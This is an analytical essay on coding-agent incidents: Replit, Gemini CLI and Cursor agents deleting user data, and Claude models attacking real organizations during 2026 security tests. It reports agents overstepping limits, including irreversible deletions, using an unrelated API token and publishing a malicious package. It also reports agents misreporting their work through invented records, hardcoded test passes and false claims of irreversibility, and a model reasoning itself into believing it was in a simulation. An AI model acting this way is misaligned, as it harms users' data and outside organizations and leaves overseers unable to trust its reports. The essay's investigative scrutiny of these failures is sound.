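In his July 20 post, Masad promised Lemkin a refund and said Replit would "conduct a postmortem to determine exactly what happened". He did not explicitly say that the company would publish the postmortem, though many readers thought he meant that.

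No full postmortem is known to have been published. The closest is Replit's 589-word blog post, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*. It mentions Lemkin's case and presents the new features as a way to prevent similar ones: checkpoints that capture a whole project, separate databases, an agent that consults the documentation, and the planned chat-only mode. Plushcap's index of the company's blog, *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), lists it among seven posts from that month. Masad also gave the interview to Fast Company, which billed it in the headline as an explanation of "what really happened".

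These sources establish what Replit changed, but they omit the command that emptied the database, the time it ran, what the queries had returned, and whether Lemkin's instruction was still in the context window at that moment. The agent could quote the instruction when Lemkin questioned it, but that doesn't prove it could read the instruction when it deleted the data. Replit may well have learned all this in an internal review. If it did, publishing the log could have settled whether the queries came back empty and how many records the agent deleted.

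### Lying or confabulation

Lemkin accused the agent of lying, and much of the coverage repeated the accusation. The dates don't support the claim, made by SFist and the OECD entry, that the agent invented data to cover up the deletion. Lemkin was complaining about invented people on July 13 and fake reports on July 17, and he found the database empty on July 18. In his later account, SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production*, he says the false data was there to cover up bugs. Lemkin also wrote that the agent "hid and lied about" the deletion, but in the exchange that Tom's Hardware reports, it admitted the deletion as soon as he asked.

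A speaker deceives a listener by having information that a statement is false and making it anyway so that the listener will believe it. Confabulation lacks that intent but can produce the same sentences. An agent's transcript shows what it had read before it made a claim, which makes it fairly easy to check the first condition, whether the agent had information that the claim was false.

The rollback claim looks like confabulation. The agent had not seen the documentation, and it had nothing obvious to gain from the claim. An agent trying to hide the damage would probably not tell its user that the loss was permanent. Fortune reports that Lemkin considered the possibility that the agent didn't know what recovery options existed.

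Lemkin eventually found a database of 4,000 fictional people, and it is harder to judge whether these were a deception. Programmers often fill an unfinished app with sample records to check that its pages work, and an agent that has learned from their code will do the same. If the agent labelled the records as samples in its code or messages, creating them was poor work on a live database but not deceit. The case for deceit would be much stronger if it told Lemkin that people it had just generated were real contacts.

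The test results are the strongest evidence for Lemkin's view. An agent that writes a fixed result into the code still has that line in its context, or recently did. If it then reports that the test succeeded, it contradicts what it just wrote. But that contradiction alone doesn't show that the agent meant to mislead. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested falsely reported success often enough that no special plan is needed to explain this report.

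The agent's statement that it had been "lazy and deceptive" should not settle the matter either. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who wrote about the case that month, suspected that Lemkin had routinely pressed the agent until it agreed that it had made everything up. If so, Lemkin may have used the word "deceptive" before the agent did. A system that can confabulate excuses can also confabulate a confession of lying, and this agent confessed to destroying backups that still existed.

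Lemkin later partly changed his view. SaaStr's *The Complete Guide to Vibe Coding* describes a pattern in which an agent fails at a task, tries other approaches, and after several failures makes up data so that the task appears to have worked. The guide attributes this to training that rewards being helpful and producing output. It also says, without offering evidence, that admitting defeat "feels like failure to the AI". The pattern could be checked against Replit's logs. If the guide is right about it, invented records should appear mostly after a run of failed attempts. If they appeared just as often on the first try, sample data would be the better explanation.

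Analyst Torsten Volk told TechTarget that the model "does not know what it doesn't know" and predicts whatever sounds right. His explanation fits the rollback claim well but is less convincing for the hardcoded tests, where the relevant fact was in the agent's own code.

Three kinds of evidence would help to tell the explanations apart. The tool results would show whether a test had failed, or had never run, before the agent reported a pass. The chain of thought might include something about keeping the failure from Lemkin, though the absence of this would prove little. Researchers could also rerun the agent from the same point and vary what it had been told. If it stopped calling rollback impossible once it had the documentation, ignorance was the cause. If it admitted that tests had failed when told that Lemkin would inspect the output, but claimed they had passed when told that he would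 not, that would be hard to explain as anything but deception. These reruns would require the transcript, which nobody outside Replit has.

### Does scolding an agent make it worse?

Lemkin scolded the agent a great deal. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke argues that this was a practical mistake. A language model continues the conversation it is given, and Goedecke pictures it as occupying a point in a space of possible personalities. Training puts it near the cheerful, competent assistant, but its own earlier messages then move it. A model that has called the user "bro" once will probably do it again. Similarly, a model that has made a visible mistake is more likely to make another, because the conversation now looks like one with an incompetent assistant. Forcing it to write a long confession adds more text of that kind.

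He recommends correcting the error matter-of-factly and moving on, or starting a new conversation if there isn't much to lose. He thinks the best option, if the tool allows it, is to go back and rewrite the message that came before the mistake.

Goedecke reports no experiment, and Lemkin's sessions fit the theory only loosely. The agent did break another freeze on July 20, after two days of reproach. But it had been inventing people since July 13, and no freeze was enforced on either date. The project was also getting larger and more complicated, which makes errors more likely for anyone. A fair test would start every run from the same transcript containing one mistake, respond with a tirade in some runs and a plain correction in others, and compare the errors on the next task. The Stack's editor remarked in passing that telling a model off "does sometimes work".

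The SaaStr guide advises adding "NO CHANGES WITHOUT ASKING" to every prompt and estimates that such rules cut unwanted changes by about 80%. That figure is a user's impression, and the guide warns that the effect disappears within a few prompts once the user stops repeating the rules.

Lemkin's accusing question, whether the agent had deleted everything without permission, invited agreement, and he learned little from the answer that he had not put into the question. He could have asked which commands had run since his last message, what each had returned, and which checkpoints still existed. The agent might have answered the last question wrongly, but asking for a list of checkpoints would at least have sent him to the screen where Replit kept them.

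Replit's rollback could have done what Goedecke recommends. According to the guide that The Stack quotes, it restored the agent's conversation along with the code and the database, so the agent would resume from a point before the mistake. It would also have removed the exchange about the deletion from the agent's context, so anyone who asked about it afterwards would have got a new explanation. The original answers survive because of Lemkin's screenshots.

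## Coding agents on the files they lost, from Gemini CLI to Claude Code

Three days after Jason Lemkin found his Replit database empty, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost the files in a test folder to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, where people type commands in a text window. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the loss to July 21, 2025, and links to Gupta's bug report on GitHub, which included a record of the session. He also published a write-up, which programmers argued over on the forum Hacker News. The site frontpage has a copy of the thread.

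The Replit agent had told Lemkin that it panicked. Gemini suggested that a particular command might have failed, so people could check its account against how Windows works.

### The commands in order

Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI as an alternative to Claude Code, according to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025). He asked it to rename the folder it was in and move all the files there into "anuraag_xyz project". Gemini answered that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed to create the new folder and then move the files.

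It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, to make `anuraag_xyz project` next to the folder it was working in. From then on it acted as if the new folder existed. Gupta later concluded that `mkdir` had failed, because he could not find the folder.

The next command was `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The two dots mean the folder one level up, and the asterisk is a wildcard for every file. Hacker News users who went through the session noted that only subfolders remained in the original folder afterwards. A wildcard move normally takes loose files and leaves subfolders behind, but Gemini seemed not to expect this and tried to move the subfolders separately.

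When Gupta looked for the new folder and it wasn't there, he asked Gemini to undo the changes. Gemini searched several times, found nothing, and told him that it had lost his data.

Whether Gemini should have noticed the problem earlier depends on what the computer sent back. Gemini CLI's documentation page *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)* says that the agent receives a command's normal output, any error message and an exit code, which is zero if the command succeeded. It advises checking the errors and the exit code. WinBuzzer, following Gupta, blames Gemini for never confirming that `mkdir` had worked, which it could have done with one more command to list the parent folder. But the agent may have received poor information. One Hacker News user had seen coding agents that could not tell whether a terminal command had failed, and others that received too little of the output for it to be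 useful.

### Three files and a missing folder

Gupta thought the `move` command had destroyed the files by giving them all the same name. This can happen on Windows, but doesn't always.

Suppose someone uses the Windows `move` command to put letter.txt, budget.txt and photo.jpg, one at a time, into a folder named Archive that does not exist. As Ribbit App Development's *Move to a Different Directory* explains, a file goes inside the destination if that is an existing folder. If nothing exists at that path, Windows treats the last part of the path as the file's new name, so the first command renames letter.txt to Archive. If the user or the settings allow overwriting, the second command replaces the letter with the budget, and the third replaces the budget with the photo, leaving a single file called Archive that contains the photo.

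The result is different if a single command with a wildcard moves all three files. It also depends on whether the command runs in the older Command Prompt or in PowerShell, where `move` is another name for the `Move-Item` command.

| How the user moves the three files | What Windows does | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Command Prompt, one command per file, overwriting allowed | Gives each file the name Archive in turn | The last file |
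| Command Prompt, one command with a wildcard | Reports an error | All three files |
| PowerShell, one command with a wildcard | Renames the first file Archive, then reports an error | All three files, one under the wrong name |

Microsoft's *Move-Item* describes the PowerShell result, using the example of a missing folder called Textfiles. In Command Prompt, a backslash at the end of the path would prevent the loss even when the user moves one file at a time, because Windows then reports an error if the folder is missing.

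### The challenge to Gupta's reconstruction

Gupta wrote that Windows had expanded the wildcard and renamed every file to `anuraag_xyz project`, so that each one overwrote the one before. WinBuzzer presented this as fact, and Slashdot repeated his claim that only the last file survived. But Gupta had warned in his analysis that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows tool and that an AI had helped him analyze the failure and write the explanation. He wanted experts to tell him whether it was right.

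Several Hacker News users told him it wasn't. One of them, layer8, wrote that Windows stops a wildcard move to a missing folder with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Ribbit App Development also says that such a move causes an error. Gupta had apparently started Gemini CLI from PowerShell, but according to the tool's documentation, it passes commands on Windows to cmd.exe, the program behind Command Prompt, and Google says the same in a later version. Neither PowerShell nor cmd.exe would have overwritten a whole folder of files in response to that one command.

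Gupta also wrote that Microsoft's documentation described the renaming, but Microsoft's page on `move` doesn't mention it. According to that page, the command asks for confirmation before overwriting a file unless it runs inside a batch script (a file containing a list of commands). A series of separate moves could therefore have done what Gupta described if Gemini CLI ran them in a way that turned off the confirmation prompt. But the command people quote from his session used a wildcard.

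If Gupta was right, his desktop (the parent folder) should also have contained a file called `anuraag_xyz project` with the contents of the last file Gemini moved. A user called clippyplz found no such file in the recorded output and called its absence "the smoking gun".

Nobody in the thread on frontpage had a fully convincing alternative. One commenter thought the files might have reached a new folder in the parent directory, and that Gemini then searched for it in the wrong place. In that case `mkdir` had worked and nothing was lost, but Gupta should have found the folder when he looked for it. Others suspected that a sandbox, which limits the files a program can touch, had blocked `mkdir` because the new folder was outside the project. That would explain the missing folder but not why the files left the old one. Another user guessed, without offering evidence, that the tool had detected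 the forbidden destination and deleted the files instead of moving them, which would be a serious bug in Google's software.

A direct test would be to install the July 2025 version of Gemini CLI on Windows and repeat the commands on dummy files, with the sandbox on and off. Google had the best chance of finding the cause, but Slashdot reported that it had not answered Mashable's request for comment before the story ran.

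### Whether Gemini named the faulty step

Gemini began its answer to Gupta with "I have failed you completely and catastrophically" and said that a review of the commands confirmed its "gross incompetence". It then said that the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted the moves that followed as successful, when they had sent the files to "an unknown location".

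Gemini did name a step, and "likely" was fair, since a failed `mkdir` fits the missing folder better than anything else on record. But it doesn't explain the loss, because in the three-file example the folder is missing in every row of the table and files disappear in only one. Gemini did not mention overwriting. Gupta added that part with help from an AI, and news stories then put his explanation next to Gemini's confession as if each supported the other.

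| Gemini's statement | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It lost the files | Gupta reported them gone | Confirmed, on Gupta's word |
| `mkdir` "likely failed silently" | Gupta found no new folder; a failure would normally produce an error | Unverified, though a failure is likely |
| The files went to "an unknown location" | The command named a destination, but nothing turned up there | Unverified |
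| Security limits kept it from searching outside the project folder | It had just run commands aimed at the parent folder | Unverified and doubtful |
| The loss was "irreversible" | Nobody has reported a recovery | Unverified |
| It was grossly incompetent | No record could show this | Unverified |

In the forum thread *Another AI fail*, a commenter with the username immutable objected to the phrase "an unknown location". Gemini had the list of its own commands, so it should have been able to say where it had tried to put the files, even if it could not look there. The full path from the `move` command would have been useful because Gupta could have checked it himself. A good test of any agent's account is whether it includes such details.

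Another commenter in that thread pointed out that Gemini CLI had a sandbox and a way to revert changes that users could turn on. If Gupta had left the revert feature off, Gemini may have been correct to use the word "irreversible", but the data would then have been unrecoverable because of a setting, which the confession did not mention. Vanlightly argued in a blog post about the Replit and Gemini cases that both agents had failed twice, first by breaking something and then by being unable to fix it, and that developers should plan for repair from the start.

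The words "gross incompetence" may not reflect how badly Gemini did, because Gemini models of that period often used such language when nothing had disappeared. One Hacker News user posted lines from a single coding session, including "I am beyond embarrassed" and "I have made another inexcusable error", and said that Gemini wrote such things even when the user had typed nothing after the first request. Another user got "I have wasted your time" from Gemini 2.5 Pro during ordinary debugging, while Claude Sonnet 4's messages stayed cheerful whatever happened. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that the amount of self-blame depended more on the model than on the damage. They also show that a user does not have to scold an agent, as Lemkin did, to get a harsh confession.

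### Naming a command and naming a fault

Gupta ended his write-up ready to pay for Claude, hoping for an AI that "doesn't accidentally delete my files". Hacker News users who already had Claude replied with accounts of their own losses. One had given it a to-do list, and it started on a task that the list marked as finished, deleting the existing database code and writing it again. The user recalled that Claude, when asked why, said it thought it was supposed to do that task, had seen files in the directory, and so had deleted them. It is hard to verify whether Claude held that mistaken belief, but the user could check the order of events it described against the list and the session.

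Another user asked Claude to clean up some code. It searched for an unused function, then deleted the whole file, `main.rs`. Unprompted, it wrote "Oops! I made a mistake" and ran an undo command. The user thought this was the wrong command, but it worked because the setup saved a version of the project after every step. The transcript shows the faulty command a line or so above the admission, and the restored file confirms that the agent had correctly identified which command was at fault.

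An undated *Incident Report* on the forum of Cursor, another maker of coding agents, describes an agent that was building a test screen for an Android app and trying to clear out one folder of temporary files. The agent said it ran `rmdir /s /q`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. It said that the quotation marks around the path broke when PowerShell passed the command to cmd.exe, and that Windows began deleting from `C:\`, the top of the drive. The user lost most of the desktop and nearly all of the project, but "Access denied" errors protected most of the system folders.

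The agent also blames itself in this report ("This was entirely my fault"), but its explanation can be tested. A programmer could replace `rmdir` with `echo`, which only prints text, and see what path cmd.exe receives. If the path came through intact, the explanation would be wrong. The damage can also be checked, since a deletion that started at the top of the drive should have hit folders unrelated to the project. The loss of the desktop suggests it did.

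In September 2026 a developer described a larger loss in a Reddit post. Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, which used "allegedly" in its headline. The agent reportedly said it had broken something, which acknowledges the result but doesn't explain which command ran or why.

If the reported count and duration are right, the files disappeared at a rate of about 468 a second. An agent choosing files one by one could not work that fast, so the cause was probably a single command or script that deleted a whole tree of folders, much like the `rmdir` in the Cursor case. The mistake could have been a bad path, a cleanup script with too wide a scope, or a correct command run in the wrong folder. Both figures come from the developer, who has since deleted the post, so the evidence behind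 TechRadar's story is now harder to find.

Two months later, in November 2026, a Claude agent reportedly deleted a law professor's syllabus and lecture notes and blamed its own "carelessness". A careless person could have paid more attention and usually does on other days, but it is much less clear what the word means for an agent. It could refer to several different failures. The agent might have read the file names and ignored them, never listed the folder, or misunderstood which files the professor wanted to keep.

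A log can't disprove an agent's claim that it deleted a file through carelessness. If the agent says that `mkdir` failed, an exit code of zero would count against it. But the only sign of carelessness is the deletion itself, so any command that deleted the wrong file will seem to confirm the claim. Rerunning the agent from just before the deletion could help to separate the possible causes, with a complete list of the folder's contents in some runs and a clearer instruction in others. If the list alone stopped it from deleting the file, missing information would be a better explanation than carelessness.

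The two kinds of answer also lead to different repairs. If `mkdir` failed, the agent should check that the folder exists before moving anything. If `rmdir` was broken, the repair is to limit where the agent can delete. Google's later documentation for Gemini CLI describes settings that let users block particular commands, such as `rm`, the usual delete command on Mac and Linux. It warns that one type of block only matches text and is easy to get around, so a backup the agent cannot reach is still safer. The professor could have used either measure, but would have needed the transcript to know which command to block.

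## The Cursor agent on the PocketOS deletion, April 2026

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent why, and the next day he published its answer on X in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The post had more than 6.8 million views within five days, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

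Crane also published the exact command that caused the deletion, and the company that hosted the database explained how its system had responded to it, so outsiders can check more of this agent's answer than of the answers from Replit's agent or Gemini CLI.

Three companies supplied the tools, and some reporters confused them. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, developed by Anysphere, Inc., according to Slack's app directory. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, which rents out servers and storage. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026) wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product. SpaceX now owns Anysphere, but in April it had only an option to buy the company. The purchase took effect on August 14, according to Nordqvist's *SpaceX completes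 all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (2026).

### From a staging task to a deleted volume

According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in staging, a copy of an application where developers test changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a password or key was not the one the system expected. Without stopping to ask, it searched for an API token, a long password that lets a program send commands to an online service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

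Railway confirmed that this credential was one of its own tokens, and the command in Crane's post went to Railway's address. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) instead describes the credential as a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he wrote that he had no idea it could do anything else. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had the widest access Railway offers, covering everything in the customer's account. Customers could also create tokens for a single workspace or project, and limit a project token to one environment, such as staging. This contradicts Crane's claim that Railway had no way to limit a token by environment.

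Crane had a better case about limiting what a token can do. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, but he does not describe one that can only manage domains. If Crane needed the token to manage his live service's domains, even a well-chosen one might have been able to delete the live database. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's setup screens did not make the right choice obvious.

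The agent used the token to send a single `volumeDelete` request with the ID of a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files. Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately, without asking for confirmation. Crane said it took nine seconds. If someone had deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their projects, the company would have waited 48 hours before removing the data.

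The deletion also removed the backups because Railway tied them to the volume. Its documentation page *Backups* lists this among the known limitations: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Another customer, tlonny, had already asked about this on Railway's forum. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny asked what would happen if the production volume were accidentally wiped, and was told that there seemed to be no protection.

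The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their reservations. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

### What the agent confessed to

The agent's answer opened with a rule in quotation marks, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and went on, "and that's exactly what I did." It wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume's ID, and had not read Railway's documentation. It then quoted another rule, "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks, and concluded, "I violated every principle I was given".

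The answer Crane published contains no apology and no promise to do better, though Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) and Mallett's headline both reported it as an apology.

| The agent's statement | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted a database volume | Crane published the command; Railway confirmed the call | Confirmed |
| Crane had not asked it to delete anything | Crane agrees | Confirmed, on Crane's word |
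| It wanted to "fix" the credential mismatch | Nobody has published its chain of thought | Unverified |
| It guessed that only staging would be affected | The call hit production, but no record of a guess is public | Unverified |
| It checked neither the volume ID nor the documentation | The full session would show this; Crane published only part of it | Unverified |
| Its rules restricted destructive git commands | Crane says this matches Cursor's documented prompt and his project's rules | Confirmed, on Crane's word |
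| It violated every principle it was given | The deletion was not a git command; its full instructions are not public | Contradicted for the git rule; the rest unverified |
| The deletion was irreversible | Railway restored the data | Contradicted |

Programmers use Git to keep track of versions of their code. The rule about it would forbid, for example, a forced push, which can overwrite colleagues' work, but it does not literally cover a request to a hosting company. The agent argued that the rule applied because deleting a database is "far worse than a force push". That is reasonable, and anyone who wrote such a rule would presumably want an agent to extend it that way. But Crane later shortened the rule to one against "destructive operations", which makes it appear that the agent broke a direct order. The original rule was limited to git, so the instructions may not have explicitly covered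 the deletion.

Crane also wrote that the agent had listed its safety rules and admitted to breaking every one. The agent's closing list contains four failures (guessing, acting without a request, not understanding the action, and not reading the documentation), and only the first matches a rule it had quoted. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* treats the line about guessing as an instruction the agent had received, which is the most likely reading. But Crane did not publish his rules file or the exact wording of his question, so the agent could also have been quoting an angry message from him.

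Crane, the agent and Railway all say the agent deleted the volume to get past the credential problem, but this is weak support for the motive because all three accounts may come from the agent. Crane puts the word "fix" in quotation marks, as the agent did, and may have taken the motive from its answer. Railway could see the request arrive but not the agent's reasoning, so Abdelwahab was probably relying on Crane's post.

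### What the agent could have known

The agent seems to have answered in the same conversation, with its instructions and at least some of its commands still in the context window, so it is striking that it never mentioned the token. It had searched for a credential, found one meant for another job, and used it on a live account. A security reviewer would probably start with that search. Crane must have learned about it some other way, most likely from the session record. Someone who read only the confession would think that the agent already had permission to delete volumes and used it carelessly.

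The agent could have looked up Railway's documentation, although it was not part of Crane's task. In mid-April, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the delete command would permanently remove a volume and all its data. The guide defined a "volume instance" as a volume in a specific environment, but the delete command applied to the volume itself. A careful reader might have inferred that one volume could exist in both staging and production and that deleting it would remove it from both, but the guide did not say so explicitly.

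Railway has not said whether that happened. Abdelwahab refers to the target only as a production volume. If staging and production shared an ID, the agent's guess describes the mistake precisely. If the ID belonged to production alone, the agent picked the wrong volume and was also wrong to call it "a staging volume". The project's settings from before the deletion would show which is true, but neither Crane nor Railway has published them.

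The agent could not have known some other facts. Nothing about the token showed how much it could do, and even its owner didn't know. The agent also could not see that Railway, the hosting company, kept a second set of copies elsewhere, so it wrongly called the deletion irreversible. The Replit agent had made a similar error about rollback, but the Cursor agent's claim matched Railway's own documentation.

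A Railway employee's answer in an earlier case also supported it. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer used the same command to remove one of two conflicting volumes and picked the one that held the production data. antjanlaban (2026) asked in *Postgress volume lost* whether any snapshot survived. A Railway employee answered that the command "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period", and did not mention any other copies.

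### How the data came back

When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. A day or so later, he announced that it had. He told ABC News that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "stepped in fast" when he found out and had the data back within 30 minutes. Cooper also gave the figure of 30 minutes, counted from when he and Crane got in touch. He cannot have been counting from Crane's first message, because Crane says he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and quotes Cooper's reply that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

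Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for hardware failures and natural disasters, whether or not a customer has set up backups. He also wrote that the deletion had made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests that they may still have existed. Railway has not made clear which set it used. Either way, Crane's statement that the deletion had destroyed his backups was wrong, though it fairly described what he could see.

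It is hard to tell how much the publicity helped. The customer who made the same mistake on April 13 received a flat no, while Crane recovered everything after a post that millions of people saw. But the employee who answered that customer mentioned a duplicate thread, where they may have received a fuller reply.

Railway changed the command so that it waits 48 hours, like the dashboard, and also delays deleting backups. Railway also promised to make the choice of token clearer. The delay was working in August, when a customer complained in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that they could not delete a volume. Railway sent an automated reply that the 48-hour window was a safeguard and that nobody could shorten it.

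The fix covers less than some customers assumed. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, learned that the grace period applies to a deleted volume but not to a wiped one, which Railway empties without removing. Another customer, who had destroyed data with a database command and had read Abdelwahab's post, asked for the same rescue in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The answer was that Railway had restored PocketOS from a snapshot because the agent had deleted the whole volume, and that it could not undo individual database commands. In December 2026, Railway's documentation still listed the loss of backups as a result of wiping a volume.

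ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that neither had addressed its part in the deletion. No later explanation from either company is known. Crane had specific questions for Cursor, whose documentation described "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands likely to damage a production system. The guardrails may not have recognized a web request as dangerous, or Crane's settings may have left them off. Cursor could probably find out from its records.

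### Confession or permissions

Crane treated the answer as proof of what went wrong, writing, "This is the agent on the record, in writing." Many programmers disagreed. A commenter on Hacker News argued, much as Benj Edwards had in 2025, that the model could not look back, and added that a completely different model would also make up an answer if given the text of the session. Another commenter wrote that the internal states behind the decision are gone once the model finishes writing, so asking has limited but not zero use. Barak, Wu and colleagues would dispute that those states are inaccessible.

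Someone with the full session could compare the agent with other models by cutting the session off just after the deletion, giving it to several models and asking each one why it had deleted the volume. If they all confessed to guessing, the PocketOS agent's confession would not be evidence of special insight into its own decision. The confession could still be right, because anyone who read a session with a deletion and no earlier check could conclude that the agent had failed to verify.

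An investigator could test the guess more directly by rerunning the agent many times from just before the deletion and, in half of the runs, adding a line stating that the volume also serves production. If the agent stopped deleting the volume in those runs, a mistaken belief about staging would be a good explanation. If it still deleted the volume, the cause given in the confession would be wrong.

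The rival explanation emphasizes access and storage. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* said that prompts can guide an agent's behavior, but permissions determine what damage is possible. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* called the poorly supervised agent only one ingredient of the disaster. Crane largely agreed, despite his headline. Most of his post is about Railway's missing confirmation step, its powerful tokens and its backups, and he wrote that system prompts "cannot be the only safety layer".

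This explanation has much better evidence behind it. Railway confirmed that the token had full access, that the command ran immediately and that the backups disappeared from view. The customer who lost a volume on April 13 had the same result, although by that customer's account no agent chose the volume. Railway has since changed the command, so a user whose agent made the same mistake today would have two days to undo it.

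Weak permissions do not explain why the agent went looking for a token. Many programs never touch the powerful passwords stored in files on the computers they run on. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" the token, whereas Abdelwahab wrote that the agent found it on the user's machine. Narrower access is the remedy if an agent uses the access it was given, but an agent that searches for more also needs monitoring. Cooper's wording shifted the blame to the customer and the agent, which was in Railway's interest.

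Crane's own part in the deletion is easy to miss in the confession. He had stored the token in a file that the agent could read, and apparently nothing required the agent to get approval before it sent the request. Gizmodo's writer said such a forceful confession would make them worry that the mistake was their own. The agent took all the blame, and the only problem it identified for Crane to fix was its tendency to guess. His rules had probably already forbidden guessing in capital letters.

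## Claude's statements that it was in a simulation, 2026

The PocketOS agent explained itself after the deletion, when Crane asked. In 2026 several of Anthropic's Claude models attacked real organizations during security tests, and most of their account of what they did comes from the chain of thought they wrote during the attacks. Anthropic later published excerpts of it and, for one model, a whole transcript. The rest of their account comes from answers to questions Anthropic's researchers asked them afterwards.

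The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. The company began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

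Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python code. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its practice target partway through the test and broke into an unrelated company's system. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag in its practice target, came across a real company with almost the same name, and copied and altered that company's data.

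### The explanation of July 30

Anthropic explained the attacks mainly by what the models believed. It wrote that Mythos 5 had believed the registry was part of the simulation, and that this kind of mistake was arguably reasonable for a model that had been told it was offline. It judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. This explanation admitted that the setup was botched but was favorable to the models, which Anthropic sells.

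Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated the claim that Mythos 5 had uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation".

The statements the models made about the outside world are fairly easy to check.

| Model | Statement | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Outside machines installed its package | Contradicted |
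| Mythos 5 | Those machines were scripted actors in the exercise | Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security vendors that scan new packages | Contradicted |
| Mythos 5 | If the internet was real, publishing the package would be a real attack | A real company lost credentials | Confirmed |
| Research model | It was on a sealed replica of the internet | It had broken into a real company's system | Contradicted |
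| Research model, later | Its target was a real company outside the exercise | Anthropic found the same | Confirmed |
| Opus 4.7 | Its target was a real company | Anthropic found the same | Confirmed |
| Opus 4.7 | The exercise authorized the attack | The company had no part in the exercise | Contradicted |

In July, Anthropic's only evidence that the models believed these statements was that they kept writing them. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was more cautious. It reported that Mythos 5 had also attacked real people in one of AISI's own tests, but its researchers were not yet sure "to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

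US Representative Greg Casar (2026) made the same point in a letter to Anthropic on September 2. The company had told him earlier that Mythos 5 correctly recognized that publishing the package would be a real attack if the environment was real, but then "convinced itself" that it was still in a simulation. Casar replied that he had asked for evidence other than transcripts because a model could reason its way past its own correct conclusion in this way. He also complained that the company had told him very little about the results of its follow-up experiments.

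### The revision of September 9

A week later, Anthropic published the results in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and withdrew its July explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents.

Anthropic now attributed the attacks to two faults in the models, biased reasoning and recklessness. It uses "biased reasoning" to mean reading evidence selectively to justify what the model is already doing, and "recklessness" to mean continuing a task even when this could cause harm. It still thought that the attacks would not have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended, but it no longer used the unintended connection to excuse the models.

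This revision was against the company's interest, which is a reason to trust it. It came with the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check the quotations from that run, but they can't check the experiments without access to the models involved.

Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. At action 81 of 1,881, the model noticed that the registry's sign-up page had bot protection and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It next acknowledged in its reasoning that uploading the package to the real registry would not be okay, then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

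Claude gave poor reasons for saying it was in a simulation. It didn't recognize the authorities that certified its connections as secure, although they were genuine. It also took the date, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment, but the date was correct. The year may have looked invented because a model's training data ends some time before its release.

### The same evidence in and out of context

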